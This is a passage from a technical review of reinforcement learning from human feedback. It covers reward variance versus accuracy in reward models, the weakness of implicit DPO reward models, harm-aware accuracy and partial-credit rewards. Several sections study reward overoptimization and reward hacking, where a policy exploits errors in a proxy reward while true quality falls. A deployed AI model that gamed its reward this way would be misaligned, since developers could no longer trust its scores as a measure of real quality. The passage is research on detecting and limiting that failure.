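| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, scores shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the shrunken ArmoRM raised the ground truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. This was almost guaranteed, since the policy received hardly any signal on half the prompts. More surprisingly, for the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the ground truth reward faster than training on ArmoRM's original scores, which are the ground truth in this experiment.

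The advantage faded with longer training on a proxy, as the ground truth reward levelled off sooner and could even fall, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. With accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach the same ground truth reward while moving less far from where it started, as measured by KL divergence. High variance therefore helps most when training steps are limited, and accuracy helps most when developers want to keep the policy close to the original model.

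After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in ground truth reward was 0.834. For accuracy, averaged over on-policy and off-policy pairs, it was −0.397. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.940. These figures rest on a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to have low variance, and the correlation for variance alone was much weaker when they repeated the experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B:

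| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and ground truth gain | Variance with accuracy, and ground truth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, SFT on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.732 |

Razin and colleagues suggest that the correlations were lowest after SFT on UltraFeedback because the reward models trained there had similar variances. Across the experiments, reward variance predicts quite well how fast the proxy reward rises, as the theory implies. It predicts the ground truth reward poorly unless one also knows the proxy's accuracy.

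An experiment with four public reward models supports this. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward in the main runs. But it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and it never produced the largest gain in ground truth reward:

| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
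| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Gain, Pythia-1B after SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Gain, Llama-3.2-1B after SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Gain, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |

A different reward model worked best for each policy, and the one with the highest RewardBench score worked best for only one of them, though some of the margins are within the noise. For Pythia-1B, the best reward model had the lowest reward variance of the four (0.405, against 0.528 to 0.549 for the others), so choosing by variance alone would have been worse than choosing by RewardBench score.

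### Why not scale up the rewards?

Razin and colleagues argue that scaling up the rewards doesn't solve the problem of low variance, even though multiplying every reward by a constant c multiplies the variance by c². They reason that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the trends. This is expected with Adam, the optimizer they used, because it largely cancels any constant that multiplies the whole gradient.

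In the three-response example, multiplying the accurate scores by about 16 would raise their variance to 0.25. But 97% of that variance comes from C, which the policy produces once in a thousand samples. Most batches would contain only A and B, whose scores would still be 0.16 apart.

The team also normalized the reward models in a different way, giving each the same average variance within prompts. The models' original variances still had a correlation of 0.936 with the gain in proxy reward. Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship is robust. But after this rescaling, their theorem gives the same minimum time for every model, up to the constant K, so it doesn't explain the remaining differences between models.

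GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group can harm training when the differences between those rewards are meaningless. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that common image reward models give nearly identical scores to different images for the same prompt. Dividing by the scores' tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages, and the policy then optimizes for them while image quality gets worse. More reward variance is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality.

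### Where accuracy is enough

How much accuracy matters also depends on how developers use the reward model. In Best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the policy and return the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, since it picks the best of any N candidates however close the scores are. In the example, 1,000 samples would include C about 63% of the time. Best-of-N would then return C with the accurate scores but B with the misranked ones.

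In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on a larger scale. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on their new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with performance in Best-of-N sampling. They also used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. Very low accuracy predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or stages of training, even if the reward model had a top score.

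This agrees with the theorem that the best reward model depends on the policy, but it doesn't test reward variance, because a reward model from another lineage might either give the policy's responses rewards that are too similar or rank them wrongly. Shang and colleagues later found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with policy improvement in their experiments, and they recommend measuring accuracy on prompts close to those used in training.

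*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a similar split between the two uses. Three reward models performed about equally well in Best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO. The cause there was reward hacking, not slow training. (The "variance" in its title refers to disagreement in human preferences.)

### Later tests of reward variance

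Two studies compared reward models directly, and the results favored the one with more variance. *EditScore* (2025) trained one reward model for image editing on labels from GPT-4.1 and another on labels from GPT-5. The GPT-5 labels were more accurate, but the GPT-4.1 labels gave a wider spread of scores (a standard deviation of 2.87 against 2.53) and led to a better policy. The improvement was small (5.83 against 5.77, with GPT-5 as the judge), and other differences between the two reward models could explain it.

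In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of examples but gave nearly constant rewards within each group of responses. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and trained the strongest policy. But the study measured this variation in only eight groups of four responses, at step 800 of training. By then, each policy had already learned to produce responses that its judge scored highly, so near-constant high scores could be a result of training as well as an obstacle to it.

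Other researchers have tried to raise the variance deliberately. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the rewards within each group to maximize their variance without changing the average or reversing any ranking. The adjusted rewards take at most three distinct values: the maximum, the minimum and one in between. If four equally likely responses score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. In experiments with a Pythia policy and ArmoRM as the ground truth, this method reached a higher ground truth reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps.

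Yang and colleagues present this as practical support for the theory, but GRPO's rescaling cancels any overall increase in variance. Only the pattern of rewards still differs, with the top two responses here getting the same high reward and the bottom two the same low reward. Coarser rewards may help for other reasons, such as hiding small errors in the reward model.

*MMR1* (2025), which selects training prompts by reward variance, adds theoretical support. It proves a bound in the other direction, under which higher variance guarantees a larger expected improvement, and extends the bound to GRPO.

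### Why a DPO model makes a poor reward model

The reward models so far were all explicit. An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding h of the whole prompt and response and computes the score ⟨u, h⟩, where u is a learned vector. Any language model can also serve as an implicit reward model, with the score β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) that appears in the DPO loss. One can train both kinds from the same language model, on the same pairs and with the same loss. Yet *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that the implicit kind consistently did worse. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

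Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can recognize good answers without being able to generate them. This counters one existing explanation, which was that generating a good answer is often harder than recognizing one. An implicit reward model had seemed to need both skills because it raises a response's score by making the response more likely. But to score correct responses above incorrect ones by a margin δ, it never needs to make correct responses more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If δ/β is 5, that is a factor of about 150. A model that started with a one in 10²⁰ chance of answering correctly could therefore learn to score every correct answer above the incorrect ones and still almost never produce a correct answer.

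They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. In experiments with Pythia-1B, the implicit reward model recognized correct cycles in unseen graphs with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit one at 98.0%, but failed to generate a single correct cycle. This is strong evidence that the need to generate doesn't explain the gap in accuracy, though that need could still help explain why DPO often produces weaker policies than RLHF.

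Razin and his coauthors' explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose responses are one token long, the hidden embeddings are fixed, and the model is trained to prefer Yes over No. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logits, so training changes only the unembeddings of Yes and No. The logits of Sure and Never stay the same, so their probabilities change by the same factor. The implicit reward model therefore gives Sure and Never equal scores however long it trains, which is 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can rank Sure above Never if the hidden embeddings place Sure near Yes and Never near No.

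With longer responses, the effect can be worse than a tie. The change in an implicit score depends on the same inner products and coefficients that underlie the CHES score. A coefficient is positive when two positions contain the same token, but can be negative when they contain different but interchangeable tokens, such as synonyms. Raising the score of one response can therefore lower the score of a paraphrase.

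In a controlled test, the team wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

The results were less clear with realistic data. The team trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. To test changes in wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. For RewardMATH, they used math problems from RewardBench. The table shows average accuracy.

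| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The RewardMATH results fit the explanation well, but the UltraFeedback results fit it less well. Changing the wording narrowed the gap between the two kinds of reward model from 0.106 to 0.063, whereas greater dependence on tokens should have widened it. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses. That could explain why a gap exists before rewording, but not why rewording shrinks it. They also have no explanation for why the implicit models did better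 on math and code after training on chat, and they acknowledge that other factors are probably involved.

Explicit reward models also spread the scores of different responses further apart in these tests. According to the theory of reward variance, this should make them better for training a policy with reinforcement learning, apart from any advantage in accuracy.

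## 2026: reward errors that do no harm or help, and the link to reward overoptimization

Reward variance affects how fast a policy learns from a reward model. Researchers had already studied how far a policy can follow a proxy reward before its responses get worse. In 2026, Shang and colleagues, with Razin as last author, found that some errors in the proxy reward do damage during training, some make no difference and some speed up learning.

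### How far a policy can follow a proxy

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the ground truth reward. They labeled pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against each proxy.

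The proxy reward kept rising, while the ground truth reward rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fit the ground truth reward well:

R = d · (α − β · d) for Best-of-N sampling

R = d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves the peak further out. Larger proxies had smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

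*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studied separate reward models, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. The pattern also appears in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. On a medical benchmark, the ground truth score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

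An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks responses correctly, so Best-of-N sampling can't make the responses worse. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the behavior that optimization selects.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking more strictly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base policy's behavior, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. They chose this threshold partly because they would not necessarily count mediocre results as hacking. A policy that stalls at mediocre responses, as in Razin's work, may therefore not count as reward hacking.

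They also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, then

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

The χ² divergence penalizes much more heavily than KL does the responses that the base policy rarely gives. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in true reward. In the RLHF experiment, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is within the noise. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework by training against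 the worst-case reward among those with the assumed correlation.

How far a policy should move also depends on how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain can't exceed roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)}),

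where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. They therefore recommend setting K near ln(pM), since moving further risks overoptimization. Ignoring p, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%.

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. But they optimized by Best-of-N sampling and by reweighting the base policy's responses, neither of which involves gradient steps. The formula bounds how much a policy can gain, but developers can't use it to predict whether policy gradient will achieve that gain.

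### Which responses gain probability

Shang and colleagues study the gradient steps directly. Their policy has one prompt and gives each response y a fixed feature vector φ(y). The logit of y is the inner product of φ(y) with the parameters. Under exact gradients and very small steps, it changes at the rate

Σ_z π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum is over all responses z and A(z) is the advantage of z under the proxy reward. If the features are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only the response's own term remains, and the rate is π(y) · A(y), as for a tabular policy. A response therefore gains logit quickly only if it is both likely and better than average. This leads to five types of reward error:

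| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Benign: the response does not attract probability |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never gives | Benign: the response has too little weight to affect training |
| A low score for a likely response of mediocre quality | Beneficial: the policy avoids stalling there |
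| A score for a bad response that is higher than the best response's | Harmful: training can lead to reward hacking |
| A middling score for a likely bad response | Harmful: the policy can stall there without hacking the reward |

Scoring a response too low is harmful if that response is the best one, because the reward then doesn't train the policy to produce it.

A wrong score can help. Suppose the features are orthonormal and the proxy differs from the ground truth only in its score for the mediocre response. The policy starts as follows:

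| | Best response | Mediocre response | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 in total |
| Ground truth reward | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Logit growth under the ground truth | 0.016 | 0.284 | negative |
| Proxy reward | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logit growth under the proxy | 0.020 | −0.004 | negative |

Under the ground truth, the average reward is −0.62, so the best response has an advantage of 1.62 and the mediocre one 1.42. But the mediocre response is 20 times as likely, so its logit grows about 18 times as fast. If the bad responses are numerous and equally likely (say, 79 of them with probability 0.01 each), the best response immediately starts to lose probability even though its logit rises, because the probability-weighted average logit rises faster.

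The policy then nearly stops improving. Once the mediocre response has a probability of 0.999 and the best one 0.001, the average reward is about 0.8, and the best response's logit grows at a rate of only 0.0002, about 80 times more slowly than at the start. Under the proxy, the mediocre response never gains probability, so the policy moves directly toward the best one.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best response starts with probability p, the time needed to get close to its reward is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) under the ground truth, and at most proportional to 1/p under the proxy. The difference between these bounds grows without limit as p shrinks, but their ratio grows only as p^(−1/13), so making the best response ten trillion times rarer raises the ratio only tenfold. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the proxy is many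 times faster in realistic cases, although it may be.

The theorem also requires the bad responses to have a low initial probability, at most 8% when the mediocre reward is 0.8. The example above gives them 79%, so it shows only the direction of the effect. In simulations with the same three reward values, the bad responses started with 35% to 45%, and the policy still stalled when trained on the ground truth reward and moved directly to the best response when trained on the proxy.

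This result complicates the 2025 advice about reward variance. In the example, the initial variance is 0.54 under the ground truth and 0.04 under the proxy, so choosing by variance would favor the ground truth, even though training with it stalls. Training with the ground truth is slower because its variance collapses later, when nearly all the probability is on one response, and measuring variance before training can't reveal this.

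The features of real responses are not orthonormal, and similarity between them can make the "beneficial" error of scoring a mediocre response low harmful. If the features of the best and mediocre responses have a negative inner product, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, and the policy may never reach the best response. If their features are similar enough, raising the probability of the mediocre response also raises that of the best one, so scoring the mediocre response low holds the best one back. One can see this as a counterpart of likelihood displacement in DPO, where pushing down one response also pushes down a similar one, though that comparison is an inference. Good and mediocre answers to the same prompt often have a lot in common, so it is unclear how often the error would help a real language model.

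### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware accuracy, a version of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the dispreferred response still scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt. Such a response is unlikely to gain probability, so the wrong ranking probably won't matter. Estimating the average requires a few samples from the policy (ten per prompt in their experiments), which takes much less compute than training.

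Razin and his coauthors tested the measure by training each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, separately with 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving more weight to pairs of likely responses did not consistently help. The correlations with the gain were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

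One reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, illustrates the difficulty. It had an ordinary accuracy of 0.828 for all three policies below, but very different effects on them:

| Policy | Gain with InternLM2-1.8B | Gains with the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.220 | 0.238 to 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.945 | 0.348 to 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.212 to 0.275 |

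This reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo but failed badly for the smaller Llama model. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict that failure, since the reward model's score for that Llama model (0.850) was higher than those of four reward models that worked well. A likely reason is that both measures use a fixed set of response pairs, while a policy can learn to exploit errors on responses outside that set.

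### When to give partial credit

Rewards from automatic checks raise a similar problem. If a task has two requirements, developers can give half credit for meeting one or withhold credit until the response meets both. Half credit gives partly correct responses a mediocre reward, so the policy may stall on them if they start out much more likely than fully correct ones.

To test this, Shang and colleagues added two constraints from IFBench, a set of checkable instructions, to ordinary prompts. For example, a constraint might require the response to start with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using either half credit for each constraint or a reward of 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy trained with half credit could learn that one but never the harder one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy could learn both. When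 the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. Even in the setting where it did better, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses. With some other pairs of constraints, the model learned both with half credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed, even though one constraint was much easier than the other.

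Partial credit matters most when the model almost never succeeds fully. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in an unfamiliar puzzle language. Before training, the model solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each, so rewarding only programs that passed every test gave it nothing to learn from. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct.

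Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps after the switch, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The plateau under partial credit looks like the stalling that Shang and colleagues describe, and the switch removes the reward for mediocre programs. If this inference is correct, the two studies are consistent, and partial credit is useful until the policy samples some full successes, after which it can become an obstacle.

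### Stalling early and going too far

Razin's work and the research on overoptimization both explain why the ground truth reward can end up low. Gao and colleagues plot reward against distance from the initial policy, so their curves don't show how long a policy takes to cover that distance, whereas Razin's theorems are about time. From a low ground truth reward alone, you can't tell whether a policy has barely moved and needs more training or a different reward, or has moved past the point where the ground truth reward peaks and needs to go back.

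The second benign error in the table suggests how an error might be harmless early in training and still lead to overoptimization later. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores for rare responses have little effect, but only for a limited training time. If feature vectors have length at most 1, a response must be about 22,000 times rarer for the guarantee to hold for each additional unit of time. With enough optimization, a rare response can come to dominate the model's output.

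*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two start with a probability of 0.49 each, and the third, the worst, starts with 0.02 but has the highest proxy reward. The third response becomes more likely than either of the others once its proxy reward exceeds theirs by about 3.2λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. This suggests that the ground truth reward rises and then falls because early training depends mostly on likely responses, where the proxy is more reliable, and errors on rare responses only matter later. This is an inference, but it is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation that the policy moves away from the proxy's training data.

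The KL penalty mainly keeps the policy from moving too far from the initial model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like early stopping. It did not improve the ground truth reward at any given KL distance, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticizes KL penalties for limiting the total gain without distinguishing real improvement from hacking.

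The penalty helps less with stalling. Shang and colleagues leave it out of their theory, but it can be added to the example above. When the mediocre response has a probability of 0.999, a penalty with λ = 0.1 roughly triples the advantage of the best response. The gradient still multiplies that advantage by 0.001, so the policy remains stuck for a long time. Even if training eventually reached the optimum of the penalized objective, the mediocre response would have a probability of 73% and the best one 27%. With λ = 0.05, the best response would have 73% and the mediocre one 27%. A weaker penalty therefore favors the best response when the reward is correct, but gives the policy more room to exploit the reward when it is wrong.

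The practical advice therefore differs. Research on overoptimization recommends larger reward models, more preference data and a limit on how far the policy moves. Some methods also make training pessimistic about the proxy reward, but this can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak ground truth reward than ordinary PPO. Razin and his coauthors recommend choosing a reward for the particular policy, checking that it distinguishes between the responses that policy is likely to give, and being careful about rewarding mediocre ones. Developers can follow both sets of advice, but a reward that moves the policy faster gives them less time to notice that the policy has moved too far.

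Faster learning might also bring hacking sooner, but this is an open question. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists strong optimization pressure as one of three causes of hacking, which suggests that it might. The 2025 Pythia experiment also suggests this, since training on some proxies raised the ground truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, but the ground truth reward later levelled off or declined. However, those proxies also contained errors, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

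If two proxies had the same curve of ground truth reward against distance, the faster one would reach the same maximum reward at the same distance, but in fewer steps. A developer who chose the number of steps using the slower proxy would then train too long with the faster one. Stopping at a fixed KL divergence would avoid this, but only if the curves were the same. None of these studies has tested whether they are by changing reward variance while keeping the proxy's errors fixed.
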